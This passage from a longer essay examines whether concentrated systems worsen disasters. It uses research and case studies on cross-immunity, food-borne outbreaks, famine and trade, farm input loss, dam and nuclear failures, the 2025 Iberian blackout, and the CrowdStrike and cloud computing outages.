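Travel spreads immunity as well as disease. Thompson, Thompson and colleagues (2019) modelled this in *Increased frequency of travel in the presence of cross-immunity may act to decrease the chance of a global pandemic*. In their model, a mild strain reaches a set of connected populations before a related, dangerous strain does. People who recover from the mild strain have partial protection against the dangerous one. More travel between the populations spreads the mild strain to more of them, which can make a major outbreak of the dangerous strain less likely and sometimes smaller.

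A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each case of the dangerous strain would infect two other people on average if nobody were immune. In a standard simple model, the chance that one case starts a major outbreak is 1 − 1/R, where R is the average number of people a case infects, so the chance here is 50%. If 60% of people have had the mild strain and it halves their chance of infection, R falls to 1.4 and the chance of a major outbreak falls to 29%. If travel has spread the mild strain to 80% of people, R is 1.2 and the chance is 17%.

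Island epidemics suggest that isolation can make an epidemic of a familiar disease larger, while regular contact spreads the cases over several smaller ones. Measles returned to the Faroe Islands in 1846 after an absence of 65 years, and about 6,000 of the 7,800 inhabitants fell ill. The Danish physician Peter Panum found that none of the old people who had caught it in 1781 caught it again. In large, well-connected cities of the time, measles circulated so often that most adults were already immune.

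But travel also brings more infected arrivals. In the example with R at 1.4, three arrivals would have a 64% chance of starting at least one major outbreak, compared with 50% for one arrival in a population with no immunity. Cross-immunity reliably outweighs extra arrivals only if it pushes R below 1, because every chain of infection then dies out.

The model also requires the mild strain to come first, to resemble the dangerous one closely enough, and to leave protection that lasts until the dangerous one arrives. Thompson and colleagues suggest that cross-immunity may help to explain why no pandemic since 1918 has been as severe. HIV fits that explanation poorly, since it has killed more than 40 million people, although over decades. COVID-19 began within a year of the paper's publication. Four coronaviruses that cause common colds had already spread around the world, and whatever protection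 they gave was not enough to stop it.

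## Has concentrated food production made food disasters worse?

A large dairy buys milk from many farms, mixes it in tanks and sends it to shops in several states. Plants that grind beef or make liquid egg also combine supplies from many farms. A fault at one of these plants can affect all its customers within days, even if they live hundreds of miles apart.

Pooling also makes contamination more common. Suppose a hundred farms each sell raw milk to their own customers, and each farm's milk carries harmful bacteria on 1% of days. On an average day, 1% of customers get contaminated milk. If one dairy mixes all the milk, the tank is contaminated on 63% of days, and everyone may drink some of the bacteria. The dairy therefore has to kill them, usually by heating the milk briefly (pasteurisation). If pasteurisation fails on one day in 1,000, a customer's daily chance of getting contaminated milk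 falls to about 0.06%, a sixteenth of the risk from the separate farms. But when contaminated milk does get through, it may reach the customers of all hundred farms. Pasteurisation also doesn't protect against bacteria that get in afterwards.

### Three contaminated foods

In spring 1985, Salmonella bacteria, which cause fever and diarrhoea, got into milk after pasteurization at a dairy near Chicago, and at least 12 people died. *Massive outbreak of antimicrobial-resistant salmonellosis traced to pasteurized milk* (Ryan, Nickels and colleagues, 1987) linked more than 16,000 confirmed infections to two brands of milk from the plant. Its two surveys suggested that about 169,000 or 198,000 people were actually affected. Supermarkets in four states sold the milk, and more than half of the first 765 patients were children under ten, according to *Milk-borne Salmonellosis* (1985), a bulletin from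 the CDC, the US disease-control agency.

Investigators suspected several causes. Food Manufacturing's *40 Years Later, Revisiting the Worst Salmonella Outbreak in U.S. History* mentions a valve that may have let raw milk mix with pasteurised milk, and a screw-on pipe cap whose threads may have harboured bacteria. Most dairies pasteurise milk after blending skimmed milk and cream, but this one pasteurised first, so nothing killed bacteria that got in during blending. The same strain had caused smaller clusters of illness over the previous ten months, which suggests it had been living in the plant.

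In 1994, ice cream from the Schwan's plant in Minnesota caused a national outbreak of Salmonella. The pasteurised ice cream mix was contaminated on its way to the plant in tanker trailers, some of which had carried raw liquid eggs on their previous trip, and the plant did not pasteurise it again. Hennessy, Hedberg and colleagues (1996), in *A national outbreak of Salmonella enteritidis infections from ice cream*, estimated that 224,000 people fell ill, or 6.6% of those who ate the product, which implies that about 3.4 million people ate it. Outbreak Database's *1994 Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Enteritidis Infections Linked to Schwan's Ice Cream* lists only 593 confirmed cases and no deaths, with confirmed or probable cases in 41 states.

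A case is confirmed when a laboratory finds the bacteria in a sample from the patient. Most people with diarrhoea never give a sample, so investigators also survey customers to estimate how many fell ill. The Illinois milk outbreak had one confirmed case for every 10 to 12 estimated illnesses, while the ice cream outbreak had one for every 378. The milk outbreak was about 27 times as large as the ice cream outbreak by confirmed cases, but slightly smaller by estimated cases. It can therefore be badly misleading to compare a confirmed count from one outbreak with an estimate from another.

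Wide distribution can also hide an outbreak. *Emerging foodborne diseases*, an article on such outbreaks, points out that a few extra cases in each of many places may not stand out from the usual level of illness. An outbreak among the customers of a village dairy would be much easier to notice. The Schwan's plant made about 400,000 gallons a week for the whole contiguous United States, according to CDC's *Outbreak of Salmonella enteritidis Associated with Nationally Distributed Ice Cream Products* (1994). Minnesota officials noticed a problem because they had 80 confirmed cases in three weeks, compared with 96 in all of 1993. They questioned 15 patients and 15 of their neighbours, and found that 11 of the patients but only two of the neighbours had recently eaten Schwan's ice cream.

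In early 2026, three competing companies, Nestlé, Danone and Lactalis, recalled infant formula because it might contain cereulide, a toxin that causes vomiting. *Analysis of cereulide incident reveals persistent challenges in infant formula* (Whitworth, 2026) reports that the toxin was in a shared ingredient, an oil from a single Chinese supplier, Cabio Biotech. Parents who switched brands could therefore have bought the same oil again, and heating the formula would not have destroyed the toxin. The illnesses are hard to count because babies vomit for many reasons and doctors rarely test for cereulide. After the illnesses, international experts called for adding cereulide to the recognised hazards of powdered formula, according to *Scientists expand list of infant formula hazards* (Whitworth, 2026). The European Commission has since proposed limits on it, as described in *Broad support for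 EU’s revised cereulide controls in infant formula* (Whitworth, 2026). Regulators can learn quickly from such a failure, but factories had already sent the formula to many countries.

### How much of the harm comes from large outbreaks?

Large outbreaks account for a small share of food poisoning but a large share of the deaths in recorded outbreaks. *Surveillance for Foodborne Disease Outbreaks*, which covers the United States from 2009 to 2015, found that outbreaks with exposure in more than one state made up 3% of the total but caused 11% of the illnesses and 54% of the deaths. The average multistate outbreak therefore caused about four times as many illnesses and about 38 times as many deaths as the average single-state outbreak.

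Part of that difference comes from the germs involved. Norovirus, which causes many local outbreaks, spreads easily from a sick cook but rarely kills. The cantaloupes that killed 33 people in 2011 carried Listeria, which is far more dangerous. Smaller packing sheds might have reduced the number of victims, but they would not have made the infection milder.

Most food poisoning happens outside these large outbreaks. Schroeder, Naugle and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Estimate of Illnesses from Salmonella Enteritidis in Eggs, United States, 2000* that contaminated eggs made about 182,000 Americans ill in one ordinary year, with a plausible range of 82,000 to 277,000. The Illinois milk made about as many people ill, but eggs did so every year, so someone who wanted to reduce the expected loss would have worked on eggs first.

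The authorities did try to make eggs safer, with some success. *Salmonella Enteritidis Infections, United States, 1985–1999* (Patrick, Adcock and colleagues, 2004) found that the infection rate fell by about half between 1995 and 1999, after a range of new controls. Total outbreaks also halved, though they tripled in the western states. Eggs still caused the largest multistate outbreak of 2009–2015, which had an official count of 1,939 infections. The United States usually has about 29 Salmonella illnesses for each confirmed case, which suggests that roughly 56,000 people fell ill. This is well below the estimates for 1985 and 1994, but seven years is too short to prove that such outbreaks have become less severe.

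### Are small producers safer?

Pasteurisation is the best evidence that processing food centrally can make it safer. In 1938 milk caused about a quarter of American disease outbreaks from contaminated food and water, and it now causes less than 1%. Large dairies made it cheap to heat and inspect almost all milk.

Raw milk gives some idea of the safety people would lose without concentrated food production. *Outbreak of Salmonella Typhimurium Infections Linked to Commercially Distributed Raw Milk* describes 171 cases in a 2023–24 outbreak linked to a single dairy farm, 70% of them in children and teenagers. American researchers estimated in 2017 that unpasteurised milk and cheese cause about 840 times as many outbreak illnesses per consumer as pasteurised products. But this difference reflects pasteurisation more than the size of the producer, and a small dairy that pasteurises its milk properly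 may be as safe as a large one.

It is much harder to say whether small producers cause more illnesses per unit sold when they use the same methods. If a farm shop supplied 200 people and made 6.6% of them ill, the same proportion as in the ice cream outbreak, about 13 people would be ill. If one illness in 29 leads to a confirmed case, there would most likely be no confirmed cases, and nobody would record an outbreak. A national company with the same rate would be in the news within weeks. Outbreak records therefore tend to make small producers look safer than they are.

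Food from large producers could plausibly be either safer or less safe than food from small ones. Large plants can afford laboratories and frequent tests, while American produce-safety rules partly exempt many small farms that sell locally. On the other hand, food from a small farm may spend less time in storage and pass through fewer tanks and lorries. Splitting up production would make each outbreak smaller, but good figures on illnesses per unit sold are scarce, so it seems wrong to assume that the total number of illnesses would also fall.

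Better tracing especially reduces the damage from large outbreaks. PulseNet, a US network set up in 1996, compares bacteria from patients across the country, so it can detect an outbreak with a single case in each of twenty states, which no state would have noticed alone. It prevents about 270,000 illnesses a year, according to one 2016 estimate, largely because companies that know they can be caught take more care. Tracing doesn't always find the source. After pasteurised milk caused another outbreak in Pennsylvania and New Jersey in 2000, investigators never learned which farms had supplied the plant, according to *Multidrug-resistant Salmonella Typhimurium Infection from Milk Contaminated after Pasteurization*.

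### When a plant closes

Closing a suspect plant protects its customers from contamination, but it can leave them without food. In February 2022 Abbott Laboratories recalled powdered infant formula and shut its factory in Sturgis, Michigan, after several babies who had drunk its products developed Cronobacter infections, which are rare but can be fatal. Inspectors found Cronobacter in the factory, though the strains there did not match those from the two patients whose samples they could compare.

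The Sturgis factory made about a fifth of the country's infant formula, and supplies were already tight because of the pandemic. By late May, one retail-data company estimated that more than 70% of products were out of stock, while another estimated closer to a quarter. Other manufacturers had little spare capacity, and tariffs and labelling rules kept out nearly all foreign formula. The government eventually relaxed the rules and flew in supplies. The factory reopened in June, closed again within two weeks when a storm flooded it, and restarted in July.

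Only a handful of infections were known, but the closure made life difficult for millions of families. Concentration therefore made precaution more disruptive. A regulator can easily act on a suspicion when closing one of a hundred equal plants, because that removes only 1% of the supply, but closing a plant that makes 20% is a much harder decision. More imports would have helped, even with factories of the same size.

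Bird flu poses a similar problem because farmers normally have to kill every bird at an infected site. On 18 November 2026 Cal-Maine, the largest American egg producer, announced it would kill about 1.8 million birds at one site in Florida. Hogvet51 (2026), in *H5N1 Hits Cal-Maine Layer and Pullet Facility in Florida*, a livestock-disease newsletter, quotes a Reuters report that these were 1.4 million laying hens and 360,000 younger birds, or 2.7% of the company's flock. Kelley (2026), in *Okeechobee egg facility tests positive for bird flu*, gives a total of about 1.7 million. An Illinois outbreak the month before led to the loss of nearly 935,000 hens, according to Poultrymed's *Illinois HPAI Outbreak*. Dunn (2026), in *Bird flu confirmed at 32,000-bird free-range egg farm*, reports on an English farm with 32,000 birds, about one fifty-fifth as many as the Florida site.

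As with the boats and ships, moving the hens to fewer, larger sites changes the average loss only if larger sites have a different chance of infection. It is unclear whether they do. Closed barns can keep out wild birds, which carry the virus, but larger sites have more workers and lorries coming and going.

Even the Florida site held only about half a percent of America's roughly 300 million laying hens. National shortages happen when the virus reaches many sites in one season. The United States lost about 30 million hens in early 2025, and the average price of a dozen eggs rose above $6. The Poultry Site's *South Korea egg output falls after HPAI culls 11.3 million hens* (2026) reports that the country's daily production fell below the level needed for stable supply. Smaller farms would therefore prevent such shortages only if they also slowed the virus's spread.

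### Would smaller meat plants have coped better with COVID-19?

When the pandemic began, the 22 largest of America's 670 beef packing plants handled 72% of the cattle. In April and May 2020, illness among workers idled roughly 40% of beef and pork processing capacity, and some farmers killed pigs they could not sell. Several politicians then proposed subsidies for smaller plants.

*Concentration and Resilience in the U.S. Meat Supply Chains* (Ma and Lusk, 2022) uses a model to test whether smaller plants would have helped. It compares the actual beef industry with two hypothetical ones that have almost the same normal output, one with 22,000 small plants and the other with 30 large ones. Each plant has the same chance of closing, independently of the others, and the results come from 1,000 simulations at each level of risk.

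Average output fell by about the same amount in all three industries. If each plant has a 30% chance of closing, the 22,000 small plants lose almost exactly 30% of output every time. The 30 large plants also lose 30% on average, but they have about a 16% chance of losing no more than a fifth of output and about an 8% chance of losing more than two-fifths. For the small plants, both chances are practically zero. Large plants are therefore more likely to keep output near normal, but also more likely to cause the worst shortages. When the risk of closure was only 5%, the small plants did best on both counts.

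Large plants also process meat more cheaply. At a 30% risk, the total economic benefit was about 11% higher with all large plants than with all small ones. But nearly all of that advantage was profit for the packers, because both industries had the same normal output in the model, which left consumers and farmers about equally well off. A planner averse enough to large losses would still choose the small plants.

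Spare capacity made more difference than plant size. When Ma and Lusk let the surviving plants increase production, the average loss at a 30% risk fell from 29.8% to 16.6%. The small-plant industry and the actual industry then did about equally well, and both did better than the industry with only large plants.

The answer also depends on how closures happen. Assuming that plants close independently makes small plants look more resilient than they are, because a pandemic can close many of them in the same week. Large plants may look too resilient if every plant is assumed to have the same risk of closing, since a plant with 2,000 workers has more chances to let in an infected one than a plant with ten. Ma and Lusk defend the equal-risk assumption by citing research that capacity losses in beef plants during the pandemic did not depend on plant size. Evidence from real disruptions is thin,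 and Richards (2025) notes in *Market Concentration and Resilience in Agricultural Supply Chains* that little of it supports the common claim that concentration makes farm supply chains less resilient.

### Trade and famine

The strongest case for a large, connected food system is the decline of famine. In each of several decades in the early and mid-twentieth century, famines killed more than ten million people, when the world had far fewer people. In the 2010s, they killed hundreds of thousands.

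Trade helps because harvests rarely fail everywhere at once. Suppose ten regions each have an independent 10% chance per year of losing half their harvest, and people starve if they lose more than a fifth of their food. If the regions are isolated, each has a famine about once a decade. If they share all their food equally, famine requires at least five bad harvests in the same year, which happens about once in 600 years. Each region then has about 60 times fewer famines, but every famine affects all ten.

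Some evidence comes from colonial India, where a lack of rain raised a district's death rate far less after railways reached it. But in the famine of the 1870s, merchants used the railways to carry grain out of hungry districts to places where people could pay more. Trade therefore works best alongside relief for people who have no money.

Higher yields and incomes, medicine and the end of some disastrous government policies also saved lives, so trade and storage explain only part of the reduction in deaths. Recent famines, including those in Sudan and Gaza in the 2020s, have mostly come from war and blocked supplies. Still, a reduction of millions of deaths per decade far outweighs the toll of every outbreak described above. If connected food production has made disasters worse overall, the reason must be a failure large enough to affect most regions at once.

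### What if farms lost fertiliser, fuel and machinery?

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) examine one such failure, a worldwide loss of electricity that stops most industry. They mention solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, cyber-attacks and an extreme pandemic as possible causes, but do not estimate how likely each is.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to maps of farming from around 2010, relating yields in each small area to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, as well as climate and soil. They then modelled a scenario in which farmers have fewer of these inputs. In the first year, farmers have enough stored diesel to run their machines but only about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, and electric irrigation pumps stop. After that, the stocks are gone and farmers rely on cattle for ploughing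 and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The most industrialised farmland loses the largest share of its yield. Once stocks run out, average yields fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania and by about 44% in Europe and South America. Some areas, including parts of Central Europe, could lose 75%. Average yields fall by about 32% in Asia and 26% in Africa, with little difference before and after stocks run out. People in an African country that depended on imported wheat could still go hungry.

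Farms that would lose little of their harvest in a disaster also tend to produce little now. For example, a field that yields eight tonnes and loses 75% still produces two tonnes, more than a field that falls from two tonnes to 1.8. So even after a disaster, a field farmed with modern methods need not produce less than it would have without them. The danger is that billions more people now depend on the higher yields, much as towns come to depend on a levee.

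These figures are rough. The model compares different places as they are today instead of measuring what happens when one place loses its inputs, and it implausibly predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides. Moersdorf and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the losses. They had no suitable data on seeds, for example, and most corn farmers buy new hybrid seed from specialist companies instead of saving their own. An earlier estimate put the fall at 60%. But people could eat much of the corn and soybeans that now feed animals, so the loss of food would be smaller than the loss of crops.

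World food stocks typically last only four to seven months, and storing several years' worth would be very expensive and could raise prices for people who are already hungry. Farms could rely less on industrial inputs, but they would often need more land or labour, and small farms can be less resilient to local shocks. Moersdorf and colleagues regard a sturdier electricity supply as the most direct protection, and it would let farmers keep the higher yields that industrial inputs make possible.

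## How large are failures of dams, nuclear plants, power grids and computing services?

Dams and nuclear plants supply nearly a quarter of electricity, which runs irrigation pumps, hospitals and banks as well as homes. Each dam or nuclear plant concentrates a hazard in one place, either water that can drown people or radioactive material that can poison them. Millions of people can lose a power grid or computing service in the same minute, although neither contains anything that can drown or poison them.

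### Dams

Water that a reservoir took months to collect can escape in hours. Chinese engineers finished the Banqiao dam, in Henan province, in 1952, to control floods, irrigate fields and generate power. Cracks soon appeared, so they reinforced it to Soviet specifications, and people began to call it the "Iron Dam". Its design allowed for a flood expected once in 1,000 years.

Chen Xing, a hydrologist who worked on dams in the region, objected that the government cared more about storing water than about releasing it safely. He designed one nearby dam with twelve gates, but an official cut the number to five. Chen lost his job for complaining.

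In August 1975 Typhoon Nina stalled over Henan. Silt partly blocked the gates of the Banqiao dam, and floodwater knocked out the telephones, so the operators could neither receive orders nor warn most of the people downstream. At about one in the morning on 8 August, water poured over the top and the earth embankment broke up. The river had been bringing about 13,000 cubic metres of water a second into the reservoir, and the broken dam released up to 78,800. Without any dam the flood would still have been terrible, but its peak would have been far lower. In all, 62 dams in the region failed because the same storm overloaded them.

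Estimates of the deaths range from 26,000 to 240,000. Human Rights Watch traced the main figures to their sources. A Chinese ministry gave 85,600 deaths in a 1989 book, then 26,000 drownings in a second volume in 1992, where a footnote called the earlier number an error. Eight members of a government advisory body gave a figure of 230,000 in 1987. Part of the gap arises because the 26,000 covers only drownings, while the 230,000 probably includes about 145,000 people who died of hunger and disease in the following weeks.

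Politics may explain some of the rest. The government published its lowest figure just before a vote on the Three Gorges dam, and the eight advisers were prominent opponents of that dam. Even by the lowest figure, Banqiao killed many more people than Bhopal.

Warnings saved many lives. At Shahedian, just below the dam, people were ordered to leave, and 827 of about 6,000 died. In the neighbouring commune of Wencheng, where nobody organised an evacuation, about half of the 36,000 people died.

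But before China had many large dams, its 1931 floods killed at least 422,000 people, and a Yangtze flood in 1935 killed about 145,000. No Chinese flood since Banqiao has killed as many as 10,000. Dams are only part of the reason, along with levees, forecasts and evacuations. The National Institute for Environmental Studies' *Role of dams in reducing global flood exposure under climate change* (2021) describes a model in which dams reduce the number of people downstream exposed to a hundred-year flood by about 15% over this century.

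Dam breaks caused less than 2% of the floods in satellite data from 2000 to 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *86 million people are now exposed to floods* (2021). But the share of people exposed to floods from dam breaks rose by 177%, more than for any other cause of flooding.

Newer dams seem to fail less often. The International Commission on Large Dams found in 1995 that about 2.2% of dams built before 1951 had failed, compared with 0.5% of those built later. But the newer dams had had less time to fail, and the count left out China, which had about half the world's large dams and the worst dam failure.

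A fourfold improvement would also not be enough for the very largest reservoirs. Three Gorges can hold about forty times as much water as Banqiao and its neighbour Shimantan, which failed the same night. If the harm grew in proportion to the water, Three Gorges would have to be forty times less likely to fail to break even. It may well be, because it is concrete, which survives overtopping much better than earth does. But dams also need upkeep. In 2023 a storm burst two neglected dams above Derna, in Libya, and thousands of people died.

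### Nuclear power

Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by listing the ways a plant could fail and working out the probability of each. For most reactors, these analyses put the chance of serious damage to the core at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year of operation. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of 10,000 to 15,000 years. Even at the higher rate, that would mean 1 to 1.5 accidents on average, but there had been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

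Three accidents are too few to prove the analyses wrong. If the true average were 1 to 1.5 accidents, the chance of three or more would still be 8% to 19%. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) therefore also examines smaller events, using a list of 99 compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Each event on the list killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage.

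The losses followed a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.7, similar to that of epidemics, so the average loss depends mostly on the largest possible accident. The safety analyses had predicted a much thinner tail, understating the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. The predicted curve dates from the 1970s, though Sornette and colleagues note that later studies broadly confirmed it.

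The gap exists partly because the analyses usually treated each reactor as if it stood alone in ideal surroundings. At Fukushima, one earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling of several reactors, and three cores melted.

Sornette and colleagues also offer a simple model of how accidents grow. At each stage, an accident either stops or breaks through another barrier and does more damage. If one accident in five gets through each barrier and each breach multiplies the damage by ten, losses follow a power law with an exponent of 0.7, as in the data. If only one in twenty gets through, the exponent rises to 1.3 and the average loss becomes finite. Better barriers make the tail thinner, while preventing accidents from starting makes accidents of every size rarer by the same factor.

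The nuclear industry seems to have been better at preventing incidents than at limiting their size. After Chernobyl the rate of incidents fell by about 70%, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the distribution of losses. They find this disappointing, since safety measures should also stop small accidents from growing. The lower rate still counts against the winding spring argument, because it means that a catastrophe at a given reactor also became about 70% less likely.

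#### Did nuclear accidents become rarer but worse?

A larger data set gave a result much closer to the winding spring argument. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 events and concentrated on those that cost at least $20 million. The rate of these events per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then levelled off. The distribution of losses seemed to change after Three Mile Island, in 1979. The median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of all the damage.

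The "dragon kings" in the paper's title are extreme events larger than the pattern of smaller ones would predict. Four nuclear accidents released far more radiation than the rest and formed a separate cluster. This could mean that an accident escalates uncontrollably once it passes a certain point, but the test used only 15 events.

A year later the same team, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), enlarged the list to 216 events in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*. They concluded that accidents were becoming less frequent but more severe, and that past reforms had "apparently spawned" the extreme ones. Chernobyl and Fukushima made up 84% of the damage in the enlarged list.

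The fall in frequency is convincing, but the claim that reforms made the worst accidents worse is not. Reactors had run for a total of only about 2,000 years by 1980, and nearly 15,000 by the end of 2011. Chernobyl and Fukushima both happened in the later period. If disasters that large had been equally likely per year of operation before 1980, there would still have been a roughly 70% chance of none, so the early record may lack one simply because it is short. Companies also probably reported more small events after Three Mile Island, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge, which would lower the median without any change in safety.

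The forecasts are similarly uncertain. In 2015 the team estimated a 50% chance of another loss as large as Fukushima's within 50 years, and in 2016 they lengthened that period to 60 to 150 years. They estimate an average yearly loss of about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if one could cost ten times as much.

#### How good are the data?

There is no complete public record of nuclear accidents, so researchers compile lists from news reports, company filings and official documents. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) tested whether Sovacool's original list was a fair sample. The list had 54 accidents in the United States, but the rate in other countries implied about 15. Either American reactors had more accidents or people recorded them more thoroughly, and researchers can't tell which from the data.

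If the list is missing small accidents elsewhere, it overstates the share of large ones. Wheatley and colleagues partly address this by leaving out events below $20 million, which are easier to miss. Their tail exponent also hardly changed when they raised that threshold to as much as $1 billion. A harder problem is that an accident's cost depends on later decisions, such as how many people to evacuate and how thoroughly to clean the soil.

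Rose and Sweeting did find signs of learning. In Sovacool's data, the yearly chance of an accident at a given reactor fell from about 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010, though a shorter list from the Guardian showed no clear trend. Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts at power reactors, including a smaller one in Scotland, or one per 3,700 years of reactor operation. No power reactor has melted down since Fukushima. If melts had continued at the earlier rate, a gap this long would have had about an 18% chance of occurring, which is mild evidence of further improvement.

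Near misses provide better evidence because they are much more common than meltdowns. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) added up the chance that each American near miss would have ended in core damage. The estimated risk fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to roughly the level that plants' own safety analyses now give. So the analyses may have become much more accurate since the 1970s. However, the American regulator's models still failed to capture 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010.

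These researchers, two of whom had helped write the more alarming papers, estimated that accidents add only about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. They assumed one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, at an average cost of $100 billion. On these assumptions, the accident cost per kilowatt-hour is similar to that of wind and solar power and several times lower than that of fossil fuels. The estimate depends on the average cost of an accident, which is hard to know because the distribution of costs has a heavy tail.

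In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) attribute 95% of the risk to external factors. They calculate that new designs focused on these factors could reduce accidents like Fukushima to about one every 300 years worldwide.

#### Deaths per unit of energy

Nuclear power has killed few people in accidents for the electricity it has produced, which is the strongest reply to worries about nuclear accidents. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, and about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. A country that replaces coal with nuclear power therefore accepts a small chance of a very expensive accident but avoids many deaths every year.

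Hydropower causes about 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour in the same comparison, but only 0.04 without the 1975 Banqiao dam failure, which accounts for nearly all of its recorded deaths. One accident could also raise nuclear power's average, but it would have to kill more than 100,000 people to bring the average near hydropower's, and about 2.5 million to bring it near coal's.

The severity of a failure also depends heavily on whether it is measured in deaths or money. The Fukushima nuclear accident cost about $166 billion, and Wheatley and colleagues attribute at least 573 early deaths to the evacuation. The Banqiao dam failure probably killed more than a hundred times as many people but caused about $500 million in recorded property damage. As societies grow richer, failures cost more, even where better warnings and medicine reduce deaths.

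### Power grids

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. After a 49-member investigation, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to a combination of faults in how the system controlled voltage.

Voltage in a grid is somewhat like pressure in water pipes, and it has to stay within limits. Long power lines push it up when they carry little power. Generators and other equipment can pull it down by absorbing "reactive power", which moves back and forth on the grid without doing useful work. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) sets out what happened:

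1. During the late morning, power and voltage began to swing back and forth. French and Spanish operators changed the flows of power to stop the swings. This worked, but it left some lines lightly loaded, so the voltage rose.
2. Spain had coils called shunt reactors for absorbing reactive power, but operators had disconnected some of them when the swings pulled the voltage down. Staff had to reconnect them by hand, and by 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use.
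3. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules expected. Wind and solar plants mostly absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so whenever their output dropped, they absorbed less and the voltage rose further.
4. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation in Granada disconnected. Another 727 megawatts followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces one second later.
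5. Each loss raised the voltage and made more generators disconnect to protect themselves. The grid began to cut off customers automatically, which is the normal response to a shortage of power, but this could not stop a failure caused by high voltage.
6. By 12:33:21 Spain and Portugal had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, and the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

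The first three losses of generation came to about 2,000 megawatts, or 8% of what Spain was using, and the whole peninsula lost power within seconds. Safety equipment caused much of the collapse, because disconnecting a generator at high voltage protects it but worsens the problem for the others. Many generators' settings did not match the official requirements or the needs of the grid. Spain also allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which plants disconnect, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts.

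PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control and disagreed with commentators who blamed solar and wind power. He seems right, since the investigators recommend changes that existing technology allows, such as having more plants respond to voltage. But Spain had added renewable plants faster than it had updated the rules for running them. Adams saw the same kind of lag in trains that grew longer before their brakes improved.

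#### Did interconnection help or hurt?

Interconnection made the failure larger. The first disconnections were all in Spain, and Portugal lost no generation until 12:33:18. If the two grids had been separate, Portugal would probably not have lost power that afternoon. The measures that steadied power flows between Spain and France had also helped raise the voltage.

The links with France then disconnected, which limited the damage. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, but ENTSO-E found no disturbance in the rest of Europe.

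They also helped bring the power back. A power station normally needs some electricity to start, so operators restarted a few hydroelectric plants that can start without it and drew power from abroad. France began supplying northern Spain again within about 15 minutes, and Morocco supplied the south soon after. Spain later helped restore power in Portugal. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that full recovery took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Without neighbours that still had power, both countries would have had to rebuild their grids from the few hydroelectric plants alone.

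The blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years, yet news reports linked fewer than a dozen deaths to it. Hospitals had generators, the weather was mild and most people had power again by the next morning. An outage of several weeks would be far worse, because generators would run out of fuel and water pumps would stop.

### Computing services

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

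CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside the operating system to detect attacks, so an error can stop the whole computer. According to the company's own analysis, the update made the software look for 21 pieces of information when it had received only 20. It tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have used, which crashed Windows. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they never checked the 21st.

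The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they started, so they could not download the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. This is a clear example of a common-mode failure, since the machines belonged to thousands of separate organisations and had little in common except the security program.

Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, but large organisations that run essential services were especially likely to use the company's software. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

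If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour before sending it to the rest, perhaps 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases of this kind. Their drawback is that customers who receive an update later remain exposed a little longer to the new methods of attack it describes.

#### Cloud outages

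Many organisations now rent computing from a few large cloud providers instead of running their own servers. These four failures happened within six months in 2025, and the explanations come from the companies' own reports.

| Date | Provider | Cause | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Google Cloud | A rule with blank fields crashed the program that checks customers' requests | Over 7 hours for some services |
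| 20 October | Amazon Web Services | Two automatic processes clashed and erased a database's internet address | 15 hours |
| 29 October | Microsoft Azure | A faulty settings change spread through the network that delivers web pages | 8 hours |
| 18 November | Cloudflare | A file for detecting bots became too large for the program that read it | 3 hours for most traffic, 6 in total |

None of these failures involved an attack or a broken machine. In three of the four, the provider's own system copied a bad file or setting across the world within minutes. That speed is normally useful because it lets a provider block an attack everywhere at once.

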